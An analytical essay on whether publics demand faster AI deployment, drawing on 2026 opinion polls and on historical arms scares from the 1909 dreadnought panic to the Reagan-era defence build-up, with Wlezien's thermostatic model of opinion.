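# When publics demand faster AI deployment rather than more caution

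## What it means for a public to demand speed

A public demands speed when people ask their government to build or release a technology sooner than it plans to. They may do this through polls, votes, donations or protest. In 1909, many Britons demanded more battleships than the government had planned, and in the 1980s, American AIDS patients demanded drugs that regulators had not yet approved.

Artificial intelligence (AI) looks like the opposite case, at least in the United States. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important aim for the government. Slightly fewer than half rated competing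 with China that highly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

American leaders nonetheless defend speed by appealing to the nation's needs. On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether it should. Trump answered that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). This is the race argument: a country must develop AI quickly because a rival, usually China, will otherwise get ahead.

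Trump did not say that voters were asking for speed. He could be right about what the country needs, and voters could go along with him, even if no one had asked for it. But one can also turn the race argument into a prediction that people who see a rival approaching will want to hurry. Whether that prediction is true doesn't depend on whether the policy is wise.

Demand for speed also depends on what a government and its companies are already doing. In the thermostatic model of opinion, people ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want and stop asking as they get it. The 8% figure for Americans may therefore be low partly because they are already getting so much of the speed they might otherwise ask for.

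### Demand and the things that resemble it

People can accept what their leaders do without having asked for it, which political scientists call a permissive consensus. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and had them rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The average rating was on the accepting side of a seven-point scale for every use in every country, except for the fully autonomous defence system in Britain. Respondents who rated a use "completely appropriate" accepted it, but they gave no view on whether the army should have it sooner. A government can slow deployment without losing many votes if the public only accepts it, but may lose votes with every delay if the public demands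 it.

People can use a product without wanting its makers to move faster. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, while 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. At least 12% of all adults must therefore belong to both groups, and the actual share is probably much higher. Their position is consistent, just as a commuter can drive to work every day and still want a lower speed limit.

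People can want their country to lead in AI without wanting it to move faster. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 9% wanted the government to put developing AI as quickly as possible ahead of safety rules. A country can keep its lead while slowing down if its rivals slow down too. The wish to lead is also milder than the 79% suggests. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important and 34% considered it only somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to Gallup's figure, but almost half of that group did not feel strongly about leading.

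A public that demands speed may want a technology built sooner, released sooner, or both. Building and releasing are separate decisions, and the gap between them can be wide. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, recounts how Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, but in April 2026 restricted its release to a vetted group of partners working on defence. Many Americans make the same distinction for weapons. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even the research. A poll that asked only whether to "develop" such weapons would have combined the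 first two groups.

Civilian and military uses also need separate treatment. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, taking jobs, including his own. Someone with that worry could hold any view about software that analyzes satellite photographs for the army.

### Three ways of asking

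Pollsters ask about the speed of AI deployment in three main ways, and much of the confusion about what publics want comes from treating answers to one kind of question as answers to another.

With a pace question, the pollster asks only about speed. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. They didn't specify who was advancing, compared with whom, or what would be lost by slowing down, so respondents had to fill these in themselves. One may be thinking of homework and another of missiles. The answer options matter too. Only 2% chose "too slowly" in that Pew survey, against 8% in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. Part of the gap may arise because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99% without any such group.

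A trade-off question makes people choose between speed and safety by naming what they would give up. Gallup's respondents could keep the rules that make AI safe and protect data "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or go as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules. The wording is fair because each option states its downside. The question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more lopsided. It asked whether people supported or opposed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but didn't mention what might go wrong without them. Pollsters can also present a rival's gain as the downside. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in an April 2026 survey that a majority supported stricter rules even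 if the country might lose its lead.

Some survey questions specify what a rival is doing, which can change people's answers. In August 2018, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" and then repeated the question with the words "if we know adversaries already are developing them" added. Support rose from 30% to 45% and opposition fell from 39% to 25%. The undecided share barely changed, so the net gain came almost entirely from people who had just said no. Gallup found a similar shift for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% favoured the United States developing these weapons and 48% opposed it, but 53% were in favour and 32% against if other nations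 developed them first.

It is tempting to conclude that these people do not know their own minds. But suppose that someone ranks the possible outcomes like this:

1. Neither country builds the weapon.
2. Both countries build it.
3. Only the rival builds it.

A citizen may most want neither her country nor its rival to build a weapon, but prefer that both build it than that only the rival does. Without changing that ranking, she can answer differently depending on the question. Asked whether the technology is moving too fast, she will say yes, because the world is moving from her first choice towards her second. Asked whether her country should build the weapon, with no mention of anyone else, she may well say no, because she has her first choice in mind. Once told that the rival is already building it, she will say her country should too, because only her second and third choices remain.

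The ranking leaves out a fourth outcome, in which only her own country builds the weapon. Someone who ranks that first would have said yes from the start, so the people who switch are, at least roughly, those who would rather nobody had it.

Two countries full of such people can still end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which each side arms because the other does, mistakes the other's precautions for a threat, and ends up with more weapons but no more safety. So a "yes" to a conditional question is weak evidence that people want a race. The same respondents might support a treaty just as strongly if they believed inspectors could catch cheating, but a pollster would have to ask them about that separately.

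Conditional questions also don't fully measure demand for speed, because they concern whether to build, not how soon. They also present the rival's progress as a fact, whereas outside the survey people have to judge it for themselves. In that setting, what matters is threat perception, meaning how dangerous people believe a rival to be, whether or not they are right.

### From answers to causes

None of these questions measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents picked the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. AI made the list for 7% of them in December 2025 and 21% in October 2026, but inflation and the cost of living stood at 61%. If most voters think AI is moving too fast but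 vote on the price of groceries, their leaders can allow fast deployment almost as freely as if voters had approved it. Likewise, a majority that wants faster deployment puts little pressure on leaders if it votes on other issues.

It is harder to find out why people want what they want. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more danger in AI to be less willing to let the military use it, but found the reverse. With other attitudes held equal, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk went with about 0.1 of a point more support for military AI. This effect is small; an extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma, in which people think AI is dangerous but want their own side to have it because adversaries will. Another is that a high risk rating may only show that someone thinks AI matters a great deal, not that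 she wants it kept out of use. Everyone in the survey answered once, at about the same time, so the data show that the two attitudes go together, but not which explanation is right or whether either attitude causes the other.

Researchers usually get closer to an answer with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information or wording and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. The two Brookings questions are not quite an experiment of this kind, because the same people could see both versions and notice what had changed. A proper experiment would have shown each version to a different half of the respondents.

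Experiments are limited too, because they measure how a paragraph affects people a few minutes after they read it, with no opposing argument. A real scare lasts for months, and newspapers and parties argue over it throughout. So researchers have to check historical episodes and experiments against each other.

### Three suspected causes

When a public does seem to want speed, three common explanations are a rival's progress, visible success in war, and national pride. Each can be stated as a falsifiable claim.

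One claim is that people who learn that a rival is gaining will want their own country to go faster. A strong version of this already looks doubtful for AI. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Demand for speed is nevertheless rare, and Change Research found a majority for strict rules even at the risk of losing the lead. A weaker version is still plausible, in which believing that China is ahead may make a person somewhat more inclined towards speed than she would otherwise be. That version would be wrong if randomly assigned news of a rival's progress did not change people's answers to questions about pace and trade-offs.

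This explanation would also be weakened if demand rose only when trusted politicians sounded the alarm, and only among their own supporters, because the cause would then be an elite cue (a signal from a party, leader or other trusted figure that people use to form an opinion). The two explanations are hard to distinguish. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that Gallup's conditional result echoes the way defence officials describe the race. Gallup reported the result for "other nations", which the Axios headline changed to China.

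Another claim is that a public that sees a technology win battles will ask for more of it, sooner. This is hard to test because a country whose drones are hitting their targets usually also has an enemy at its border, and fear of that enemy could produce the same demand by itself. The claim would be weaker if demand began rising before the successes did, if it was just as large for weapons that had achieved nothing, or if people approved of the successful weapon but did not ask for more of it, which would be permission rather than demand. One campaign can also push opinion both ways. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let American forces strike an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in 2026, and reports of civilian deaths that deepened concern about algorithms in combat. Their own survey predates those strikes and excluded countries with active fighting,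 including Ukraine, so it cannot settle whether success creates demand.

National pride is the vaguest explanation: people who are proud of their country, or of its engineers, want it to move faster for the sake of its standing. Enthusiasm for AI in a proud country does not establish this, because people there may expect to gain more from the technology or already use it more. There is some reason to doubt that national character explains much. In the nine-country survey, only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was within them. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about pride. The closest thing they measured was trust in the United States to behave responsibly in the world, and among Americans each additional point of trust went with only 0.06 of a point more support. But these figures are about permitting military uses, and pride might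 matter more for a national chatbot or a moon rocket. A fairer test would compare people in one country who expect the same benefits from AI, and the claim would fail for that country if the prouder ones were no more likely to say that AI is moving too slowly.

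## Arms scares from the dreadnoughts to the moon landing, 1909–1969

Four episodes between 1909 and 1969 offer a first test of the claims about rivals and national pride. In each, a rival seemed to have pulled ahead in a technology that people thought their safety or standing depended on, and the government then built faster than it had planned. The public's role varied widely, as did the accuracy of what people had heard about the rival.

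### "We want eight": Britain in 1909

In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, which made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. A country that built enough dreadnoughts could now challenge British command of the sea without first matching the older fleet. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, compares dreadnoughts to the intercontinental missiles of later decades, which people also counted to judge who was ahead. Britons counted by the two-power standard, which held that their navy should have more modern battleships than the next two navies combined.

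Britain's Liberal government, which took office in December 1905, wanted to spend less on ships and more on social programmes. It cut the number of large warships planned each year from four to three and then, for 1908–09, to two, while a German law of 1908 raised Germany's yearly number from three to four. By February 1908, Conservative newspapers were calling for seven a year. That October the Daily Telegraph published an interview in which Kaiser Wilhelm II remarked that most of his subjects were anti-British, and the Navy League, a pressure group, began to demand eight. Campaigners had therefore settled on eight before the government gave the public any official reason for alarm.

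On 16 March 1909, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, gave the official reason when he told the House of Commons that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building, as The Spectator (1909) reported. Until that winter, the usual assumption had been that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, counting the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Ministers were now planning for 17. According to The Spectator, Arthur Balfour, who led the opposition Unionists (the Conservatives and their allies), said that Germany could have 21 by July 1912, and might have 25. Britain expected to have 18, so on Balfour's figures it would no longer have the largest modern fleet, let alone one that met the two-power standard.

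McKenna had real intelligence to support his figures. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces the reports that reached the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper wrote that shipyards already had orders for two battleships that the German navy was not supposed to order until April 1909, and the British naval attaché confirmed the report. The following February, Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers who gathered information for the Admiralty, travelled to the Schichau yard at Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson later reported that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy guns and much of its armour, was buying as much nickel for half a year as the main British arms firms together used in a full year.

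At the end of March, Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done so to get a better price and still expected the ships at the normal time. The Admiralty didn't believe him, but he was right about the timing. The British had assumed that if Germany began ships early, it would finish them early. Their director of naval intelligence saw no reason why German yards couldn't complete ships in little more than two years. The yards actually needed 36 to 40 months, partly because a single combine made almost all the armour plate and usually delivered it late.

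Critics suspected that the false alarm was deliberate. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". In 1912 The Economist argued that arms firms and journalists had manufactured the panic for profit. The article survives in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, as *The Naval Scare of 1909* (1912). H. H. Mulliner, the manager of an arms firm, had been sending the Admiralty warnings about Krupp since 1906, but Seligmann found that officials distrusted him because he stood to gain, and looked for confirmation elsewhere. McKenna had made his name by cutting spending, and had to reverse his position publicly to ask for more ships. One of the admirals on the navy's governing board also gave the figure of 17 in a private letter to a fellow officer, whom he had no reason to frighten. This is good evidence that the Admiralty believed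 its own forecast. The newspapers had been asking for more ships since before the reports arrived, so they may have believed them more readily.

Nobody polled the British in 1909, so the evidence of what they wanted comes from newspapers, meetings and votes. Newspapers are a poor guide. The Conservative Daily Mail wanted two dreadnoughts for every German one and the Liberal Manchester Guardian complained of extravagance, positions largely predictable from their politics. The slogan "We want eight and we won't wait" came from a Unionist member of Parliament, George Wyndham.

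Meetings show that some people cared enough to attend, but not how many stayed at home. In April, a month after McKenna's speech, Admiral Lord Charles Beresford, one of the loudest campaigners, wrote to a Navy League meeting in Bournemouth to wish it success in rousing the nation. Papers Past's *The Naval Crisis* records him adding that there would be a panic if the country knew the truth, so even he thought the panic had yet to begin. Walter Runciman, a Liberal minister, calls the agitation "an artificially inflated scare" in Papers Past.

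The by-election at Croydon, south of London, on 29 March looks like better evidence. The Unionists held the seat with a majority of 3,948, six times their majority in 1906. Papers Past's *By-Election*, a press cable printed in New Zealand, reported that the contest had been about whether to build the extra dreadnoughts immediately. But according to The Spectator, the winner, Sir Robert Hermon-Hodge, said that Croydon had voted for both a strong navy and Tariff Reform, a plan to tax imports, and that his side would have won easily on Tariff Reform alone.

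The votes do not settle the matter, but they count against the cable. One can work out the 1906 result from the figures in the two reports:

| Party | Votes in 1906 | Votes in 1909 | Share in 1906 | Share in 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unionist | 8,211 | 11,989 | 41% | 57% |
| Liberal | 7,573 | 8,041 | 38% | 38% |
| Labour | 4,007 | 886 | 20% | 4% |

In Croydon, Labour's vote collapsed but the Liberal share did not fall. It should have fallen if voters were punishing the government for building too few ships. Some Liberals may have switched to the Unionists over the navy and been replaced by former Labour voters, but nobody can tell that from the totals.

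The order of the government's decisions is better evidence of the public's influence. McKenna and the admirals first asked for six ships and then for eight, while Lloyd George and Winston Churchill would accept only four. On 24 February, three weeks before McKenna's speech, the cabinet agreed to build four that year and to start four more by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. The clamour after the speech could at most have made the four conditional ships definite.

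Public pressure probably made it harder for the British cabinet to drop the four conditional battleships, but it was not the only reason for building them. By 3 April 1909, The Spectator had concluded from a speech by the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, that the government firmly intended to build all eight battleships, and that the condition attached to four of them was "merely a matter of form". However, the cabinet did not ask the Commons for the extra four until late July, when the mood was much calmer. Sondhaus notes that new Italian and Austro-Hungarian battleship programmes contributed to that decision.

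In the general election of January 1910, almost every Unionist candidate campaigned on the navy, and the Daily Mail ran a series of articles claiming that Germany was preparing to destroy the British Empire. The Unionists gained 105 seats, but the main issue was whether the House of Lords could block the government's budget. In Portsmouth, a naval dockyard town, the swing to the Unionists since 1906 was almost 20%, while the five other main centres of dreadnought building moved roughly in line with the country. McKenna had told Parliament that one dreadnought gave about 7,000 men work for two years, so even Portsmouth's voters may have wanted battleships for the jobs.

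Many of the politicians who wanted eight ships opposed the taxes the government proposed to pay for them. Lloyd George's budget placed three-quarters of the new taxes on the richest tenth of the population. The House of Lords, where the Unionists had a large majority, rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75. The peers had other objections, such as the new taxes on land, and they were not representative of the public. But a crowd's demand for eight battleships does not show what it would give up to get them.

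By the spring of 1912, Germany had ten dreadnoughts, by Seligmann's count. Sondhaus's list of completion dates gives nine, or ten with the Blücher, a hybrid that the British counted but the Germans did not. The two ships behind the alarm were late even by the German timetable. Hansard (1910), the record of Parliament, gives an official completion date of 8 April 1912 for both, but the yards finished one in May and the other in July. Germany reached 13 only in the second half of the year, much as Tirpitz had said, and 21 only after the First World War had begun.

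Britain had completed 15 dreadnoughts by the end of March 1912, but these included none of the four conditional ships that the crowds had demanded. The first of those was ready only in April, too late to affect the balance at the time people had feared. The four ships did help later, and Sondhaus argues that they made the race unwinnable for Germany. They also added to Britain's yearly naval spending, which rose by £12 million between 1908 and 1912, while Germany's rose by £3 million, according to The Economist.

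### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Unlike the experts in 1909, who had overestimated the rival, American intelligence analysts had underestimated the Soviet Union, judging mid-1953 the most likely date for its first bomb.

Some American scientists and officials thought the answer was a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. Few voters could have asked for one, because few knew it was possible. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes urgent, secret discussions in Washington that autumn. In October, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme. Military leaders and several members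 of Congress wanted to go ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* describes a heated controversy among scientists, politicians, officers and officials. The wider public heard of the dispute only after Senator Edwin Johnson let the project slip on television in November.

On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that, on his orders, the Atomic Energy Commission would keep developing every kind of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them, until countries had a satisfactory plan for controlling atomic energy together (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The New York Review of Books points out that he played down the news as much as he could, although The New York Times reported that he had ordered the bomb built. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, so Americans knew that their government would build the bomb but not how urgently.

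Gallup's surveys in early 1950 found that most Americans favoured making the hydrogen bomb, and that many also wanted another attempt at an agreement with Moscow on atomic weapons. These views are compatible, as are the answers to conditional questions about autonomous weapons, and Truman's statement combined them. The Nation's *President Truman Announces the US Will Seek to Develop a Hydrogen Bomb* recalls that the magazine's editors argued against developing it. Officials had conceived and debated the project without the public, so the support Gallup found is closer to permission than to demand.

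Truman's expectations about public opinion may still have influenced his decision. According to Oxford University Press, Mao Zedong had proclaimed the People's Republic of China in October, and a few days before the decisive meeting Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Truman knew that the news would soon come out and that many people would blame Fuchs for the Soviet bomb. A president who expects voters to demand a weapon can order it before they do, in which case polls will never record the demand. Truman may have acted for this reason, but he may equally have thought that the country needed the bomb whatever voters said.

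People who wanted their country to have such weapons did not necessarily want to use them. In August 1950, when American-led forces were close to defeat in Korea, Gallup found 60% against using the atom bomb there and 28% in favour. But when Gallup asked in 1951 about an all-out war with Russia, 67% said the United States should drop an atomic bomb first, and 20% said it should use one only if attacked.

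The Soviet threat turned out to be real, as Soviet physicists had been working on a thermonuclear design since 1948, well before Truman's announcement. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a two-stage weapon like the American ones in November 1955. In 1950, though, the Soviet Union was still far behind in atomic bombs, with only a handful when the United States had about 300.

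### Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. On 4 October, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans could see that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a warhead to the United States. Senator Henry Jackson called for a national "week of shame and danger", and many newspapers wrote of a defeat. In November, Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on the state of the country's missiles.

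Ordinary people seem to have been calmer about Sputnik than leaders and journalists were. In a quick survey in Washington and Chicago, Gallup found that about half of respondents saw it as a blow to American prestige, but about six in ten expected the next great scientific advance to come from the United States. Samuel Lubell, a journalist who travelled the country interviewing voters, noticed that their explanations closely followed President Dwight Eisenhower's and that few voters repeated the criticisms made by senators and newspapers. Donald Michael, a social scientist, reviewed the surveys in *The Beginning of the Space Age and American Public Opinion* (1960) and argued that leaders and journalists had attributed their own alarm to the public.

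These surveys are limited because they covered only two cities, and the first interviews came before the Soviet Union launched a dog into space in November and an American rocket exploded on its launch pad in December. Eisenhower's approval rating also fell by about 20 points during 1957, but that year he also sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation, and a recession began, so no one can say how much of the fall was due to Sputnik.

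Eisenhower told reporters five days after the launch of Sputnik that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures, which he could not share, gave little sign of a rush to deploy missiles. He did speed up some missile programmes, and in 1958 he signed the laws that created NASA and put federal money into science education. He refused to go as far as his critics wanted because he thought very large military budgets would damage the economy.

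One of the demands for more defence spending came from a panel that Eisenhower had appointed. In the spring of 1957, he asked a group under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had chaired the Ford Foundation, to study shelters against nuclear attack. The group widened its task to all of American defence and reported to him in secret on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. It recommended raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and spending tens of billions of dollars on weapons and shelters over five years. Eisenhower declined to publish the report. On 20 December, The Washington Post printed an account of it, based on leaks, that described the country as facing the gravest danger in its history. As in 1909, the public heard the most alarming version of a secret assessment, while the evidence against it stayed secret.

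The idea of a "missile gap" grew out of forecasts of this kind. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1961, against 70 American ones. Senator John F. Kennedy took up the theme in a speech that August and used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. He won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue could have made the difference, and the result is weak evidence of how many people wanted more missiles. Gallup had asked more directly about defence spending in February 1960, after more than two years of warnings. Only about a fifth of Americans said the country was spending too little, almost as many said it was spending too much, and the largest group thought the amount was about right.

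The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960. By September 1961, the intelligence agencies had enough pictures to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Historians now put the number of operational launchers at about four, when the United States already had several dozen. The Kennedy administration nonetheless continued its build-up and eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It did not need a Soviet lead, or a public that believed in one, to keep building.

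### Apollo and the price of prestige

Kennedy's decision to send people to the moon is a cleaner test of national pride, because a moon landing had little direct military use. On 12 April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Within days, an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy then asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether any space programme promised dramatic results "in which we could win". On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade.

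Gallup asked the public that same month whether they would like to see $40 billion spent on sending a man to the moon; 33% said yes and 58% said no. Apollo finally cost roughly $25 billion, and a figure closer to that might have won more support. But the timing strongly favoured an appeal to national pride, because the Soviet Union had just put the first man in space and the president was asking the nation to respond.

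Public support didn't grow much as the programme went on. The spaceflight historian Roger Launius collected the polls in *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* (2003). He found that through most of the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to increase it. Over the next three and a half years, the share who wanted cuts rose to 40% and the share who wanted an increase fell to 14%. No majority said Apollo had been worth the cost until around the time of the first landing, in July 1969, when just 53% did.

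These polls show that most Americans' pride in the astronauts was not strong enough to make them want to pay more or go faster. They may still have been proud, since someone can cheer an achievement while thinking that the money should have gone elsewhere, and hundreds of millions of people around the world watched the landing. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4% in the mid-1960s and was already falling when Apollo 11 landed. The demand for speed came from the White House. Kennedy told the head of NASA in a recorded meeting in November 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

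In 1961 the Soviet Union really was ahead in human spaceflight, but it had not decided to go to the moon. Its leaders approved a landing programme only in August 1964, so for the first three years after Kennedy's speech the United States was competing for a goal its rival had not adopted. The Soviet programme was kept secret, and its moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972.

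### Who led and who followed

| Episode | What people heard about the rival | What the rival had | Signs of public demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts | 17 to 25 German ships in 1912 | 10 that spring | Meetings, a slogan, an ambiguous by-election |
| Hydrogen bomb | An atomic bomb, years earlier than expected | The atomic bomb, and work on a hydrogen bomb | Approval of a project that officials had begun |
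| Missile gap | Perhaps 1,000 missiles by 1961 | About 4 operational launchers | About a fifth for more defence spending |
| Apollo | A lead in space | A real lead, but no moon programme until 1964 | Majorities against the cost until 1969 |

The public did not lead in any of the four cases. It came closest in 1909, when people demanded ships that the cabinet had made conditional, but politicians, newspapers and pressure groups had already supplied both the threat and the figure of eight ships. Historians disagree about how much control anyone had. Cesario (2016) argues that naval officers, journalists and politicians deliberately built a popular movement for a larger navy from 1884 onwards, but that factions and more radical campaigners began to overtake their partnership after 1906. If so, the public of 1909 was following leaders who no longer agreed on their aims.

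Comparing 1909 with 1957 suggests that it matters whether leaders agree about the threat. In 1909, Britain's minister for the navy and the leader of the opposition both told the public that the danger was new and serious, and argued mainly about its size. In 1957, a popular American president and former general said there was no cause for alarm, and many voters repeated his explanation. We would expect this if people take their view of a rival from political leaders. But the two cases differ in other ways. Britain imported much of its food, so losing control of the sea could have meant starvation. The British evidence also consists of headlines and crowds, while the American evidence includes surveys, so a poll in 1909 might have found the British public calmer than the newspapers suggested.

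The dreadnought and missile forecasts went wrong for similar reasons. Analysts estimated what the rival's factories could produce at full capacity, and politicians and columnists presented this as what the rival would soon have. Alarms are not always exaggerated, since the Soviet atomic bomb arrived four years ahead of the forecast. Scares are also easier to recognise when the danger fails to appear, so any list of famous scares will contain too many false alarms. Public demand for speed depended less on whether a forecast was accurate than on whether people believed it, and belief alone was not enough. Many Americans accepted that the Soviet Union was ahead in space but still did not want to spend more on catching up, much as many people now think that China leads in AI but do not want their own country to hurry.

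## Measuring how demand for arms rises and falls, 1973–1995

American surveys from 1973 onwards show how many people wanted more arms and whether that number was growing, which the crowds and headlines of 1909 do not. In most years the General Social Survey, run by NORC, asked a national sample whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments, and defense". An answer of "too little" is close to a demand for speed, although the question is about money rather than dates.

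### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, used these answers to test the thermostatic model of opinion. The model takes its name from the way a thermostat calls for heat only until a room reaches its setting, and Wlezien wrote it as a formula:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of defence spending people want, P is the amount the government spends, and R is how much more people ask for. Suppose a voter would be content with a budget of $200 billion and the government spends $180 billion. She says "too little". If Congress raises the budget to $200 billion, she says "about right", and at $220 billion she says "too much", though the amount she wants hasn't changed. Few voters have such a figure in mind, and Wlezien did not assume that they do. He needed to assume only that some people want more spending than others and that enough of them notice whether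 the budget is rising or falling.

A fall in R can therefore mean that people have got what they wanted or that they now want less. To tell these apart, Wlezien needed a measure of each term:

- For R, he subtracted the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little". He called the result net support.
- For P, he took the yearly percentage change in defence appropriations, after inflation. Appropriations are the sums Congress votes, which the Pentagon may then spend over several years.
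- Nobody can observe P* directly, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in, on the reasoning that people want more arms when the main rival seems more threatening. Respondents had rated "Russia" on a scale from −5 to +5, and he subtracted the percentage who liked it from the percentage who disliked it.

He then fitted an equation to the yearly changes from 1977 to 1991:

Change in R = 11.5 + 0.66 × (change in net dislike this year) + 0.60 × (change in net dislike last year) − 2.70 × (percentage growth in appropriations)

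If Congress raises the budget by 10% after inflation in a year when views of the Soviet Union don't change, net support changes by 11.5 − 27, a fall of about 15 points. Net dislike of the Soviet Union would have to rise by about 23 points that year to cancel the fall. If the budget only keeps pace with inflation, the 11.5 remains and demand rises. Appropriations had to grow by about 4.3% a year after inflation to hold demand steady, which was faster than the economy was growing.

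The equation accounts for 84% of the variation in the yearly changes, but there were only 15 of them, so the size of the thermostat effect is uncertain, though all four estimates have the same sign. The effect fell from 2.70 to 2.46 when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. In a companion article, Wlezien's *Dynamics of Representation* (1996), it was 1.90, or 1.57 with a separate allowance for 1982.

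### The Reagan build-up

The largest swing in the series came around Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980. The percentages below come from Smith (1999), *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998*. The survey did not run in 1979 or 1981.

| Year | Too little | Too much | Net support | Defence budget, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 29.8 | 22.9 | +6.9 | Roughly flat |
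| 1980 | 60.9 | 12.0 | +48.9 | Roughly flat until the autumn |
| 1982 | 31.2 | 31.6 | −0.4 | Up about 9% in the latest appropriation |
| 1983 | 25.5 | 34.3 | −8.8 | Rising |
| 1984 | 17.8 | 39.1 | −21.3 | Rising |
| 1985 | 15.5 | 42.0 | −26.5 | Spending 39% above 1979 |

Demand was growing well before the jump. Kriesberg and Klein's *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (1980) shows that the share answering "too little" rose from 12% in 1973, just after the Vietnam War, to 30% in 1978. By then, much of the public thought the United States was already weaker than the Soviet Union and falling further behind, according to Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* (1983).

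In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. By the next survey, in early 1980, the share answering "too little" had doubled. In Wlezien's terms, P* had risen sharply while P had hardly moved. Defence had also become salient. Bartels (1991) reports in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* that about a third of the public named defence or foreign policy as the country's most important problem that year.

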